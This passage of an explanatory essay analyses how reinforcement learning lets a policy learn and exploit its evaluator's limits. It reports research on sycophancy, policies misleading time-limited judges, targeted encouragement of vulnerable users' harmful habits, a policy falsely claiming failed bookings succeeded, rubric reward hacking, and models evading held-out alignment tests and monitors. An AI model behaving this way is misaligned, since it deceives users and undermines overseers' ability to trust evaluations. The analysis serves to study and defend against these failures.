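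More varied training may make reward-seeking more likely, a hypothesis that *Physics of RL* explores in a toy model.

Suppose a run has 100,000 episodes. A habit that helps in only one environment has 10,000 chances to earn a reward if the episodes are spread evenly over 10 environments, but only 100 if they are spread over 1,000. A strategy of working out what the grader wants can earn rewards in all 100,000 episodes, however many environments there are. In the toy model, with enough variety, reward-seeking becomes dominant even if it starts out very rare. On logarithmic scales, the variety needed rises in roughly a straight line as the starting probability falls. The toy model makes the hypothesis plausible, but it doesn't show how much variety a real language model would need. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the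 training pressures that make a trait more common, which could help test such hypotheses.

Hiding a boundary might work better on a reward-seeking model than on a simpler policy. Such a model acts on its beliefs, so in an unfamiliar setting it could hold back when it is unsure where the limit is, as a person with only one try would. Højmark and colleagues gave their models definite beliefs about which of two options the grader preferred, so they did not test whether doubt about the grader would make a model more careful.

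## Is a human judge's rule exposed in the same way?

Most of the evaluators in these experiments were language models or simple programs, which can score every output a policy produces. People are too slow and expensive to do that, so in *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), raters compare only a sample of outputs. A reward model fitted to their choices then scores the policy's outputs during training.

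Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, which gives the chance that a rater prefers output y to output y′ as

σ(r(y) − r(y′)).

Here r is the reward model's score, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. The fitted scores of two answers differ by about 2.2 if 90 percent of raters prefer one to the other, and by about 0.4 if 60 percent do.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) separates three things that people often confuse: whether an output is correct, whether a person with limited time would approve it, and what score it earns in training. The policy receives only the training score, so training directly exposes the reward model's boundary. That boundary reflects both the raters' weaknesses, as far as the reward model has learned them, and the reward model's own mistakes about what the raters want.

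Training can still expose the raters' own rule. If the reward model predicts their judgments well, a policy that finds the model's boundary has roughly found theirs. Developers can also ask raters to judge the trained policy's latest outputs and update the reward model with the results, which corrects some of its mistakes and gives the policy better information about the raters. The most direct route is live feedback, where users' reactions to a deployed model become its reward.

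### Judges who have no settled line

Human judges are noisy and often disagree, so they may seem to have no definite rule to expose. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), fifty online raters chose between pairs of AI answers and then explained their choices. On a fifth of the trials, the explanation page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had picked. The raters missed 91 percent of these 200 swaps, and some even praised the answer they had rejected. Their choices matched the existing labels for the same pairs only 56 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

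Written guidelines don't fully determine how human raters judge, either. *SEAS Researchers Expose Hidden “Alignment Discretion” Shaping AI Behavior*, a report from Harvard's engineering school, describes an analysis of widely used safety datasets. Principles such as "avoid harm" frequently conflicted, and raters often overrode what the written rules suggested.

A policy can learn from judges who have no definite boundary. Suppose 9 in 10 raters accept a mild sales message and 6 in 10 accept a pushier one. An accepted mild message gets a reward of 1, an accepted pushy message gets v, and a rejected message gets 0. The average rewards are 0.9 and 0.6v, so training favors the pushy message once v exceeds 1.5. If a rejected message gets −0.5 instead, the break-even point rises to 1.75. The raters don't have to agree on what "too pushy" means, and about fifty verdicts on each message would almost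 always show which one they accept more often.

Random mistakes bring these rates closer together but don't make them equal. If raters press the wrong button one time in ten, the acceptance rates become 82 and 58 percent. With no penalty for rejection, the break-even point falls from 1.5 to 1.4, so these mistakes slightly favor the pushier message.

With many levels of pushiness instead of two, the rates form an *acceptance curve*, which gives the share of people who accept each level. In the pressure example, suppose each verdict comes from a different rater and the raters' limits follow a bell curve around 0.7. Acceptance at level x still adds x to the reward, and a rejection still subtracts 0.5. The table shows the best level for a policy that can choose x exactly.

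| Spread of raters' limits | Best level | Raters who reject it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | none |
| 0.05 | 0.60 | 1.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 4.4% |
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 11% |

This is Calfee and Craswell's model again, with disagreement among judges in place of the railroad's uncertainty. The objection is right that disagreement holds the policy back, and that this restraint lasts, because more verdicts don't make the raters agree. However, the best level still crosses the limits of the strictest raters, and how many it crosses depends on the rewards. With a spread of 0.2 and no penalty for rejection, the best level rises to 0.54, and 21 percent of raters reject it.

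The code editor Cursor has used an acceptance curve. Its Tab feature suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept or ignore. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes how the company used a policy gradient to train the feature on these reactions. In a simplified version, the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If a programmer accepts with probability p, the average reward for a suggestion is p − 0.25, so the best policy makes suggestions only when p is above 25 percent.

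No programmer follows a 25 percent rule, and nobody gave the model one. The developers' choice of rewards turned millions of small, inconsistent decisions into a threshold. The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate.

### When a slight preference becomes a strong habit

Comparisons can have an even stronger effect than acceptance rates. Suppose 60 percent of raters prefer an answer that agrees with the user to one that corrects the user, and the reward model learns this exactly. Training to the optimum under a penalty of weight β then multiplies the odds of agreeing by 1.5 to the power 1/β. A policy that agreed half the time before training would agree 69 percent of the time at β = 0.5 and 98 percent at β = 0.1. At β = 0.1, the policy would almost never correct the user, even though 40 percent of raters preferred the correction.

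In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyze this process for *sycophancy*, the tendency to affirm what a user believes even when it is false. They prove that light training makes a policy more sycophantic if answers that agree with the user score higher on average than answers that correct the user. Under heavier training, a few agreeable answers with very high scores can have the same effect. The effect is small if the starting policy almost always corrects the user.

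Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favor agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses and scored them with the models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. When the researchers sampled several new answers and kept the highest-scoring one, larger samples increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the others. The experiment measured reward models, not the raters behind them, so it doesn't show how much of the bias came from people.

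Enough label noise does eventually erase the information about what people prefer. Wu trained reward models on comparisons with some labels swapped at random. Swapping about 16 percent of the labels halved a small model's average score gap between preferred and rejected answers. Halving the gap for a larger model took about 33 percent. Swaps did much more damage when they affected close comparisons.

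With half the labels swapped, the comparisons contained no information about preferences. Choosing the highest-scoring of up to 64 answers then brought no real improvement, but the corrupted reward model's own scores kept rising with more answers. It also tended to give longer answers higher scores. A policy trained on such a reward model would learn very little about people's boundary, but this wouldn't benefit people, because the policy would still exploit the higher scores for longer answers.

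### Do policies learn to mislead people?

In 2024, Wen and colleagues tested whether a policy trained on a stand-in for human judgment also gets better at fooling real people. One 7-billion-parameter policy chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and another of the same size wrote programs. The researchers hired 35 people, who had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students, who had ten minutes to judge each program. The judges could consult the passage or run their own tests, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

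The training rewards came from stand-ins for the human judges. For the questions, the researchers used either a general reward model, based on users' comparisons of chatbots, or a specialized one, based on people's evaluations of similar arguments. For the programs, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests in the benchmark, because a pilot study had found that people usually wrote only a few simple tests. This test-based reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the human judges, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation among the judges themselves.

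| Task and training reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs approved, before training | Wrong outputs approved, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 47% | 70% |
| Questions, specialized reward model | 6.0 points | 41% | 65% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 30% | 48% |

Approval rose in all three settings while correctness barely changed. Some wrong programs passed every test the students wrote, although the policy had never seen those tests. It had apparently learned people's checking habits from a reward that imitated them.

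Later work has weakened this result. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models never received the passages the questions were about. The policy received only the beginning of each passage, which in about 87 percent of cases was too little to determine the answer. The policy therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward models could score arguments only on how plausible they sounded.

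The critics then repeated the training with the general reward model. They showed both models the full passages, started from a newer language model and let the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, whereas it had not improved in the original training. According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen's team replied that limited information is realistic because human judges often can't check everything. The critics retrained a policy in only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study.

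The original study is therefore still good evidence that a policy trained against a stand-in evaluator can learn to exploit people who took no part in its training, if the stand-in shares their weaknesses. But it provides little evidence that ordinary RLHF does this when the policy has enough information to earn its reward without exploiting those weaknesses.

### Training on users' reactions

Paid raters have one advantage over users as judges: the policy usually has no information about the individual rater, so it can learn only what works on raters in general. But a user's messages may reveal what that person will approve.

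Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using language models to simulate users. They repeatedly trained a safety-trained model with 8 billion parameters to produce more of the conversations that earned a thumbs-up and fewer of those that earned a thumbs-down. The experiments covered four settings: therapy-like conversations, travel bookings, advice about risky choices, and political questions.

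In the therapy setting, most simulated users rewarded sound advice, but some rewarded encouragement of harmful habits such as drug use. Even when these vulnerable users made up 2 percent of the population, the policy learned to recognize them from their background descriptions and encourage their habits, while treating the others appropriately. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the change.

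Being able to tell users apart removes much of the restraint that their disagreement places on a policy. Suppose half of the users accept pressure up to 0.5 and the other half up to 0.9. If the policy can't tell them apart, its best choice is 0.5 for everybody, because 0.9 would earn only 0.2 on average. If it can, it chooses 0.5 for the first group and 0.9 for the second, and earns 0.7 on average.

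Williams and colleagues used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, which helped in some settings and backfired in others. In the booking setting, the booking tool failed but users couldn't see the error, so the policy learned to claim that the tool had worked. After the filtering, the policy stopped lying but began to talk users out of booking. The researchers decided how the vulnerable users would react, so the experiment shows what training does when such users exist, but not how common they are.

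Evidence from real users has since confirmed parts of this account. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict when users of Meta's chatbot would react to a message with a heart, which they did for about one message in a thousand. They then trained policies on this prediction alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety, and randomly assigned users to different versions. Hearts rose by 9.7 percent when the new reward had a small weight and by 28 percent when it had a larger one. The chatbot's tone became more cheerful, and its helpfulness score fell, more so with the larger weight.

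The policy had learned users' taste through the reward model and reflected it back to them. It also learned the reward model's errors. The reward model sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, since people rarely react to a refusal with a heart, and too much training on its scores led the policy to end its messages with "Bye! Sending Love!" None of this shows that the policy manipulated anyone.

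Real users sometimes approve of conversations that may harm them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the model might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. It found severe potential for such distortion in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. The Decoder reports that conversations with moderate or severe potential received more thumbs-up than average, although the pattern reversed in some cases. Training on such approval could reinforce the harm, but the study did not test this.

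### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

The best-known case from a deployed model is the update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released on April 24 and 25, 2025, when GPT-4o was the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on April 27 to limit the damage and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

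OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The earlier *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback.

Before release, OpenAI ran a trial with a small number of users, who seemed to like the new model. This is unsurprising, because the trial relied partly on the same kind of ratings as the new reward. The results of OpenAI's automated tests also looked good, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI released it anyway.

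This account fits the argument that users' reactions can pull a policy toward answers they approve too easily. It doesn't isolate the cause, because the update changed several things at once and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The policy also didn't need to learn any user's boundary in detail, since a general shift toward agreement was enough.

### How people and models differ as judges

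A language model can judge every attempt in a training run, but people can judge only a small share. At three minutes each, the 5.3 million attempts in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training would take people 265,000 hours to judge. At the $1.50 to $3 that Wen and colleagues paid for each verdict on a question, judging them all would cost $8 million to $16 million. Users rate outputs for free, but most leave no rating, and developers don't choose which outputs they rate. Cursor is an exception because its users accept or ignore suggestions as they work. Its model handles over 400 million requests a day, and the company can release a new version and collect the data for the next training step within two hours.

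People also make less consistent mistakes. A fixed model judge tends to accept the same flaw repeatedly, which gives a policy the hundreds of rewards it needs to exploit that flaw. A trick that works on one person may fail on the next, so a policy gains most from weaknesses that many people share, such as a liking for agreement or too little time to check. Model judges can be inconsistent too. When Wu told 15 models that they had chosen the answer they had rejected, nine almost always objected. But when Wu stated a model's choice correctly and then pressed it to change its mind, the typical model gave in 91 percent of the time.

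People who see enough outputs together can notice a pattern and change their standard. The judges in Wen's study saw each question once and did not know which policy had written the answer, and most of them made more mistakes on answers written after the policy was trained than on answers written before. At OpenAI, the people who sensed a problem before release had spent a long time talking to the model. A fixed reward model's standard doesn't change until developers retrain it, so it will keep giving high scores to a trick that its raters have already learned to reject.

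## Does an evaluator kept out of training stay hidden?

Reinforcement learning can teach a policy an evaluator's rule only if the evaluator's verdicts are used as rewards. Developers could therefore train a policy with one evaluator and check the finished policy with another. Machine learning researchers call this check *validation*. An evaluator whose verdicts are never used as rewards is a *held-out evaluator*.

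The gradient carries no information about an evaluator kept out of training. Each update depends on an evaluator's rule only through the reward R, and a held-out evaluator contributes nothing to R. Developers could replace its rule with a completely different one, and training would still produce the same policy.

Suppose, in the pressure example, that the training evaluator applies a limit of 0.7 and a held-out checker applies a limit of 0.5. With a spread of 0.05, the policy's mean settles at about 0.59, and the checker rejects about 96 percent of its draws. Because the checker doesn't affect training, the policy hasn't learned where the 0.5 limit is or to stay below it. The checker can protect people only if its results change what developers do, and those changes may affect later training.

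### Testing a model or training it to pass

Suppose developers have a long list of ideas for training an *aligned* model, one whose goals match their intentions, and one idea in ten works. They also have a test that correctly classifies 90 percent of aligned models and 90 percent of misaligned ones, but a misaligned model that fails needs only a small change to pass. The table shows what happens to 1,000 models, each trained with an idea drawn at random.

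| | Aligned | Misaligned | Share aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Pass a held-out test | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| Pass after training against the test | about 100 | about 900 | about 10% |

If developers keep the test out of training and discard every model that fails, a model that passes has a 50 percent chance of being aligned. If they penalize failure during training instead, nearly every model will probably pass, because evading the test takes a smaller change than becoming aligned. The chance that a passing model is aligned then stays near 10 percent.

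Keeping the test out of training helps much less if good ideas are rare and the test is weak. If 1 percent of ideas produce aligned models, and those models are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a pass raises the chance that a model is aligned from 1 percent to about 2 percent.

Developers also need some reason to believe that a test is right 90 percent of the time. Redwood Research describes two ways to show that a test would catch a misaligned model. Developers can check whether the model can fool the test, or they can plant bad behavior in similar models and see whether the test finds it. Redwood argues that current evaluations don't provide strong evidence of either kind.

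The example also assumes that each idea works or fails independently, which is unlikely if they all come from the same small group of researchers. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be fairly easy, in which case 20 percent of the ideas work, or very hard, in which case none do. On average, 10 percent of the ideas still work. But if alignment is very hard, developers who keep training new models will eventually find a misaligned one that passes. Across both cases, the first model to pass is aligned only 35 percent of the time.

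Discarding models is expensive too. In the original example, 18 percent of models pass, so developers would have to train five or six on average to get one. A company that can afford only three has a 55 percent chance that none of them passes. Training against the test is tempting in that position, and it can even be the better choice. The odds that a passing model is aligned are

odds before the test × P(pass if aligned) / P(pass if misaligned).

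With a held-out test, the odds that a passing model is aligned are 1/9 × 0.9/0.1, or even. Training against the test may reduce the second factor to 1, so that a pass is no evidence of alignment, but it may also increase the first. Early in training, for example, a model may be too weak to evade the test, so rewards for good behavior might have a lasting effect on its goals. Developers benefit if this training raises the share of aligned models above 50 percent. With the weak test and the 1 percent starting rate, the threshold is only 2 percent. Developers therefore have more reason to hold out a good test than a poor one.

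*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* takes a similar position on tests based on a model's written reasoning. It argues that these tests are much more useful for evaluation if developers don't train on them, and that developers should decide which to use for training and which for evaluation. It also cites a few results suggesting that training on the tests may be safe when they are strong and varied enough.

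### What a choice between models reveals

Developers use the held-out evaluator's verdicts when they decide which models to keep, even though no verdict becomes a reward. If they test 32 models and build their next system from the best one, their choice has 32 possible outcomes, so it gives at most 5 bits of information about the evaluator. Twenty such rounds give at most 100 bits, while the limit for a modest reinforcement learning run is 320,000 bits.

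Even a few bits can make a test score misleading, because the model with the best score is partly the luckiest. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, proved a limit on this effect. Let φ be a model's score on the test and μ the score it would get on average over many fresh tests of the same kind. If T is the model that developers choose, then

|E[φ_T − μ_T]| ≤ σ√(2I).

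The left side is the average amount by which the chosen model's score misstates its true level. On the right, σ measures how much scores vary by chance, and I is the information the choice contains about the scores, in *nats* (one bit is about 0.69 nats). If a score averages n independent test items, its σ is a single item's σ divided by √n. An item scored from 0 to 1 has a σ of at most 0.5. The table applies the bound to a test of 1,000 such items.

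| How developers choose | Information, at most | Average error in score, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Before seeing any scores | 0 bits | 0 |
| At random from the best 8 of 32 | 2 bits | 0.03 |
| The best of 32 | 5 bits | 0.04 |
| The best of 32, in twenty rounds | 100 bits | 0.19 |

The bound is fairly tight for a single round. If 32 models each have a true score of 0.5 and their errors are independent, the highest measured score will be about 0.53 on average. After 100 bits, the bound allows a model with a true score of 0.6 to score almost 0.8, though ordinary selection would rarely inflate a score that much. At 320,000 bits, the bound is greater than 1, so it rules nothing out.

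Russo and Zou's result covers only chance errors, which would disappear on a fresh set of questions. If a judge accepts a certain kind of bad answer on every question, it would make the same mistake on fresh ones, so the score would be stable but wrong. If one of the 32 models happens to give that kind of answer, it may get the top score, and 5 bits are enough to select it.

### Tests that release less information

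Statisticians have designed ways to reuse a test while controlling how much it reveals. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows why this is necessary by simulating an analyst who tries to predict labels from 10,000 variables. The labels were random, so no method could be expected to be right more than 50 percent of the time. The analyst kept variables that seemed to predict the labels in both a training set and a test set of 10,000 cases each. A predictor built from 500 variables scored over 63 percent on the test set, because the analyst had used that set to choose the variables, though not to train the predictor in the usual sense.

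Their remedy, Thresholdout, puts a program between the analyst and the test set. When the analyst asks how well something works, the program compares the results on the training and test sets. If they are close, it returns the training result, so the analyst learns only that the two agree. If they differ, it returns the test result with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. In the simulation, Thresholdout kept the reported accuracy within about 4 percentage points of the truth. In theory, the number of questions it can answer grows exponentially with the size of the test set, as long as few of them reveal a disagreement.

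Dwork and colleagues also describe a simpler method for yes-or-no checks, which stops giving answers after a set number of failures. A thousand pass-or-fail results could normally contain up to 1,000 bits. If the method stops after three failures, a thousand checks can produce only about 167 million different records, or about 27 bits. The results of a held-out safety test that models nearly always pass therefore reveal little about the test, even if developers run it many times.

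Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, applied a similar idea to machine learning competitions, where contestants submit many entries and see a public score after each. Their method announces a new score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. With a margin of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the announced score can change only about 20 times, even after thousands of entries. With k entries and n test items, the worst error grows roughly as the cube root of log(k)/n. If every score is announced, as is usual, it can grow as the square root of k. However, *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a weakness in the method that leads to severe overfitting when there are few test items.

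### How much harm has reuse done?

Researchers have reused some public test sets for years without such protections, apparently with little harm. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new versions of the test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labeled images that researchers had used to compare models for almost a decade. Models scored 3 to 15 percentage points lower on the new CIFAR-10 images and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet images.

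Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder. If the drop in accuracy had come from tuning models to the old images, the newest models should have lost the most, because their designers had the most earlier results to learn from. Instead, they lost less than older models did, and the ranking hardly changed. Each percentage point gained on the old images went with a gain of about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet ones.

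*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined 120 competitions on the website Kaggle. Contestants see their scores on one part of the test set during the competition, and scores on the other part decide the winners. The two scores were usually close. Even among the best entries, the difference due to overfitting was typically less than 1 percentage point of accuracy.

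Russo and Zou's bound helps explain this. Among the 34 competitions scored by simple accuracy, the one with the most entries had 35,247 entries and about 249,000 public test items. If contestants had prepared all their entries in advance, picking the best would have inflated its score by at most 0.5 percentage points on average. One of the exceptions that Roelofs and colleagues found had only 90 public test items, which raises the bound to about 20 points for the best of 1,000 entries. Similarity between models also helps, according to *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019). If two models get mostly the same items right, their scores are less likely to differ much by chance.

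These results are good evidence that a large test set can remain useful after people have selected models with it for years. But the tests compared each answer with a label that was usually correct, so contestants had no judge they could mislead with convincing but wrong answers. They were also mostly trying to build better models rather than find faults in the test.

Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard for language models, has held up less well. Its users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into scores. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that the site let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models. Choosing one of 27 versions passes on less than 5 bits of information from the evaluator, but scores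 on the site are noisy and many models score close together, so even that choice can change a model's rank.

To measure the effect, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four models ranked between them. The difference was within the margin of error, so a company could have moved up the ranking by luck alone. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. In the study's simulations, testing more versions also led to higher scores, but the study gives inconsistent figures for the size of the gain. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which enters its own models on the site.

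### Judges that make the same mistakes

A policy can learn to fool a held-out evaluator even if nobody acts on that evaluator's verdicts. Suppose a training judge and a held-out judge each wrongly accept 10 percent of bad answers. If their mistakes are unrelated, a policy that learns to exploit the training judge will still get only 10 percent of its bad answers past the held-out judge. If the held-out judge also makes half of the training judge's mistakes, the figure rises to about 50 percent, and the held-out judge's measured reliability no longer applies to this policy.

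In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the policy that learned to praise its own refusals fooled two other judges in this way. *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* also reports that gains from training against one judge carried over to judges left out of training.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured how far such mistakes spread. A 4-billion-parameter model answered grade-school math problems and judged its own answers. It then trained on pairs of these answers to prefer the one it had accepted over the one it had rejected. Zhou checked the results with a *hidden anchor*, a program that compared each final answer with the answer key. Neither the judge nor the training process had access to the key.

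After training, the judge accepted 94 percent of the model's answers, up from 72 percent, but still only about 20 percent were correct. Zhou then gave the same answers to judges not used in training. The last column of the table shows, in percentage points, how much more often each judge accepted correct answers than wrong ones.

| Judge (billions of parameters) | Wrong answers accepted | Right minus wrong |
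|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (4), used in training | 65% → 91% | 31 → 6 |
| Qwen3 (14) | 57% → 77% | 38 → 17 |
| Llama 3.1 (8) | 48% → 57% | 27 → 8 |
| Gemma 3 (12) | 76% → 92% | 21 → 5 |
| Qwen3 (4), Llama and Gemma all agree | 44% → 55% | 31 → 9 |

Every held-out judge became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Requiring three judges from different companies to agree helped less than it would have if their errors had been independent, because they shared many mistakes from the start. Before training, all three accepted the same 44 percent of wrong answers. With independent errors, that share would have been about 24 percent.

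Using all three judges in training made things worse. The model learned to satisfy them, and all three came to accept 73 percent of its wrong answers. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen judge, still kept out of training, went from accepting 56 percent of wrong answers to 85 percent. A likely reason is that an answer has to exploit a very common weakness to fool three different judges, and a fourth judge probably has that weakness too.

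Zhou obtained these large effects by making the model answer with little reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. A judge's approval rate can exceed the model's accuracy by at most the share of answers that are wrong. When the model could reason at length, about 84 percent of its answers were correct before training, so the gap could be at most 16 percentage points. After training, it was about 9 points. When Zhou repeated the experiment with a Gemma model, the judge's approval rose without any gain in accuracy in three of five runs and did not rise in the other two.

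The hidden anchor was itself a held-out evaluator, and it stayed reliable throughout because it had the answer key, so persuasive wrong answers didn't affect it. Keeping an evaluator out of training is therefore most useful when the evaluator relies on evidence that the training judge doesn't have.

A judge without an answer key can become more independent by solving the problem itself. When Zhou told the 4-billion-parameter judge to recalculate each answer and reject it if unsure, it still accepted 72 percent of wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing, it accepted 1.2 percent. A judge that works independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so the share of wrong answers it accepts can't exceed its own error rate on such problems, which was about 7 percent. Zhou also trained a model using rewards from a judge that solved each problem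 without seeing the model's answer. That judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This method needs a judge that can solve the problem and answers that are easy to compare, so it doesn't yet work for essays or advice.

### A panel of stronger judges

A judge kept out of training can still be useful when it is much better than the training judge. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at the data company Scale AI trained a 7-billion-parameter policy to answer medical and scientific questions. Each question came with a *rubric*, a list of criteria for a good answer. A training judge decided which criteria an answer met, and the reward was their weighted share of the rubric. The researchers then checked the policy with a panel of three leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, whose verdicts were never used as rewards.

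Every 25 training steps, the researchers measured how many of the training judge's new credits for meeting criteria all three panel members rejected. The weak training judge was GPT-4o-mini, and the strong one was a 120-billion-parameter model.

| Training judge and subject | Share of new credits the panel rejected |
|---|---|
| Weak, medicine | 39%, rising to 65% |
| Weak, science | 63%, rising to 75% |
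| Strong, medicine | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Strong, science | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, the policy's reward kept rising while the panel's scores leveled off. A separate medical benchmark confirmed the panel's result. The policy's score on that benchmark peaked at step 200, and by step 450 it had lost a quarter of its gain. Developers could have kept the better version by using the panel to decide when to stop training. Choosing among 18 saved versions would have passed on only about 4 bits of information from the panel.

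The researchers also found a warning sign that doesn't require another judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then compared how likely it was to write those answers with and without the rubric. The smaller the difference, the more closely the policy followed the rubric without seeing it. This measure had correlations between 0.91 and 0.97 with the panel's scores and stopped improving at about the same time as they did.

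The panel was only partly independent, however. The weak training judge wrongly gave credit about seven times as often as the strong one, but the two made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions. For example, both accepted answers that met only part of a criterion and treated a claim as present when the answer only hinted at it.

The panel also used the same rubrics as the training judge, so it could not detect anything they left out. Even with the strong training judge, evaluators who used the rubrics preferred the trained policy, while those who did not preferred the original model on 78 percent of prompts, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on such judges. The trained policy covered more rubric points, but its answers had become less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Adding more judges with the same rubrics would not have solved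 this problem.

### When developers act on a failed test

The example with 1,000 models assumed that developers throw away a model that fails and try an unrelated idea. They may instead find out what went wrong, change the training and test again. Engineers often improve products this way, but it lets the test influence training in a way that would not appear in any gradient calculation.

Suppose developers repair each failing model until it passes. Of the 1,000 models, 820 fail at first, and 810 of those are misaligned. If the repairs only teach these models to evade the test, the share of aligned models stays at 10 percent. To do as well as discarding the failing models, repair would have to make about half of the 810 aligned. Developers can't use the test to check this, since all the models now pass.

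A repair can also transmit far more than the single bit in a pass-or-fail verdict, because developers may read the model's failed answers, work out what the test looks for and write new training examples to match. Singh and colleagues measured how much training on data that resembles a test can help. They trained a model on different mixtures of data and compared the results on Arena-Hard, a benchmark based on the same kind of conversations as Chatbot Arena. When the share of Arena conversations in the mixture rose from zero to 70 percent, the model's win rate rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, but it gained little on other tasks.

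Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview has a section on the risks of contamination or "Goodharting". "Goodharting" comes from Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

The more closely a repair follows the test, the more it reveals about the test. If a model fails because a programming error rewarded lying, correcting the error gives the model no information about how the test detects lies. Adding training examples that resemble the test questions reveals much more. Developers can also abandon a training method whose models often fail. This still passes on some information about the test, but the next model doesn't train on the cases the last one got wrong.

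### Verdicts that never return to training

The reply holds fully when the held-out evaluator's results can't affect later training. Suppose a company chooses a release test in advance and applies it once to a finished model. If the model fails, the company doesn't release it, and nobody uses the result to choose, repair or design another model. Training then gets no information from the test, so I is zero in Russo and Zou's bound, and the score is right on average except for faults in the test itself.

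The same reasoning applies to a filter that blocks individual outputs after release, as long as developers don't train on its decisions. The filter may make some of the same mistakes as the judge used to train the policy, so some bad outputs may get through. But its decisions don't help the policy find those mistakes, however many outputs it blocks.

This protection weakens if the system keeps producing new outputs until the filter accepts one. A filter that wrongly accepts 1 percent of bad outputs will accept at least one of 100 independent bad outputs 63 percent of the time. Zhou found a similar effect without any training. A small model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and judged its own programs. With a single program per problem, the judge's approval rate exceeded the true success rate by 20 percentage points. When Zhou picked the program the judge rated highest out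 of 16, the gap grew to 59 points, while the share of programs that worked rose only from 27 to 29 percent.

A strict rule also has drawbacks. A company that never uses the test's results to fix its model can't learn from its failures, and it may have nothing to release after an expensive training run. If it breaks the rule and uses the results to fix the model, it needs a new test to find out whether the fix worked.

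## Does changing the evaluator during training keep its boundary hidden?

An evaluator kept out of training gives the policy no information, but developers still need another evaluator to supply the rewards. They could keep changing that second evaluator during training, so that whatever the policy learns about its boundary soon goes out of date. How well this works depends on what stays the same from one verdict to the next, because the policy can still learn anything that affects enough of its rewards.

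### A new limit for every output

In the pressure example, suppose the evaluator draws a new limit t for each output, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. A level x then earns 0.5x − x² on average, the same payoff that a person with one try and no hint expected. For a policy with mean μ and spread σ, ignoring the few draws outside 0 to 1, the average reward is

0.5μ − μ² − σ²,

which is highest at μ = 0.25. The policy settles where the cautious person did, and further verdicts don't move it. It has learned how the limits are distributed, and there is nothing more to learn, because earlier limits give no clue to the next one. The margin also lasts. With a fixed limit, a policy moves closer as its draws become more precise, but here the best mean is 0.25 whatever σ is.

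The drawback is that this evaluator gives some wrong verdicts. If the developers want to allow anything up to 0.7, it rejects a harmless output at 0.25 a quarter of the time and accepts a harmful one at 0.8 a fifth of the time. The table compares several ways to set the limit for a policy with a spread of 0.05.

| Evaluator's limit | Mean settles near | Outputs rejected | Outputs above 0.7 |
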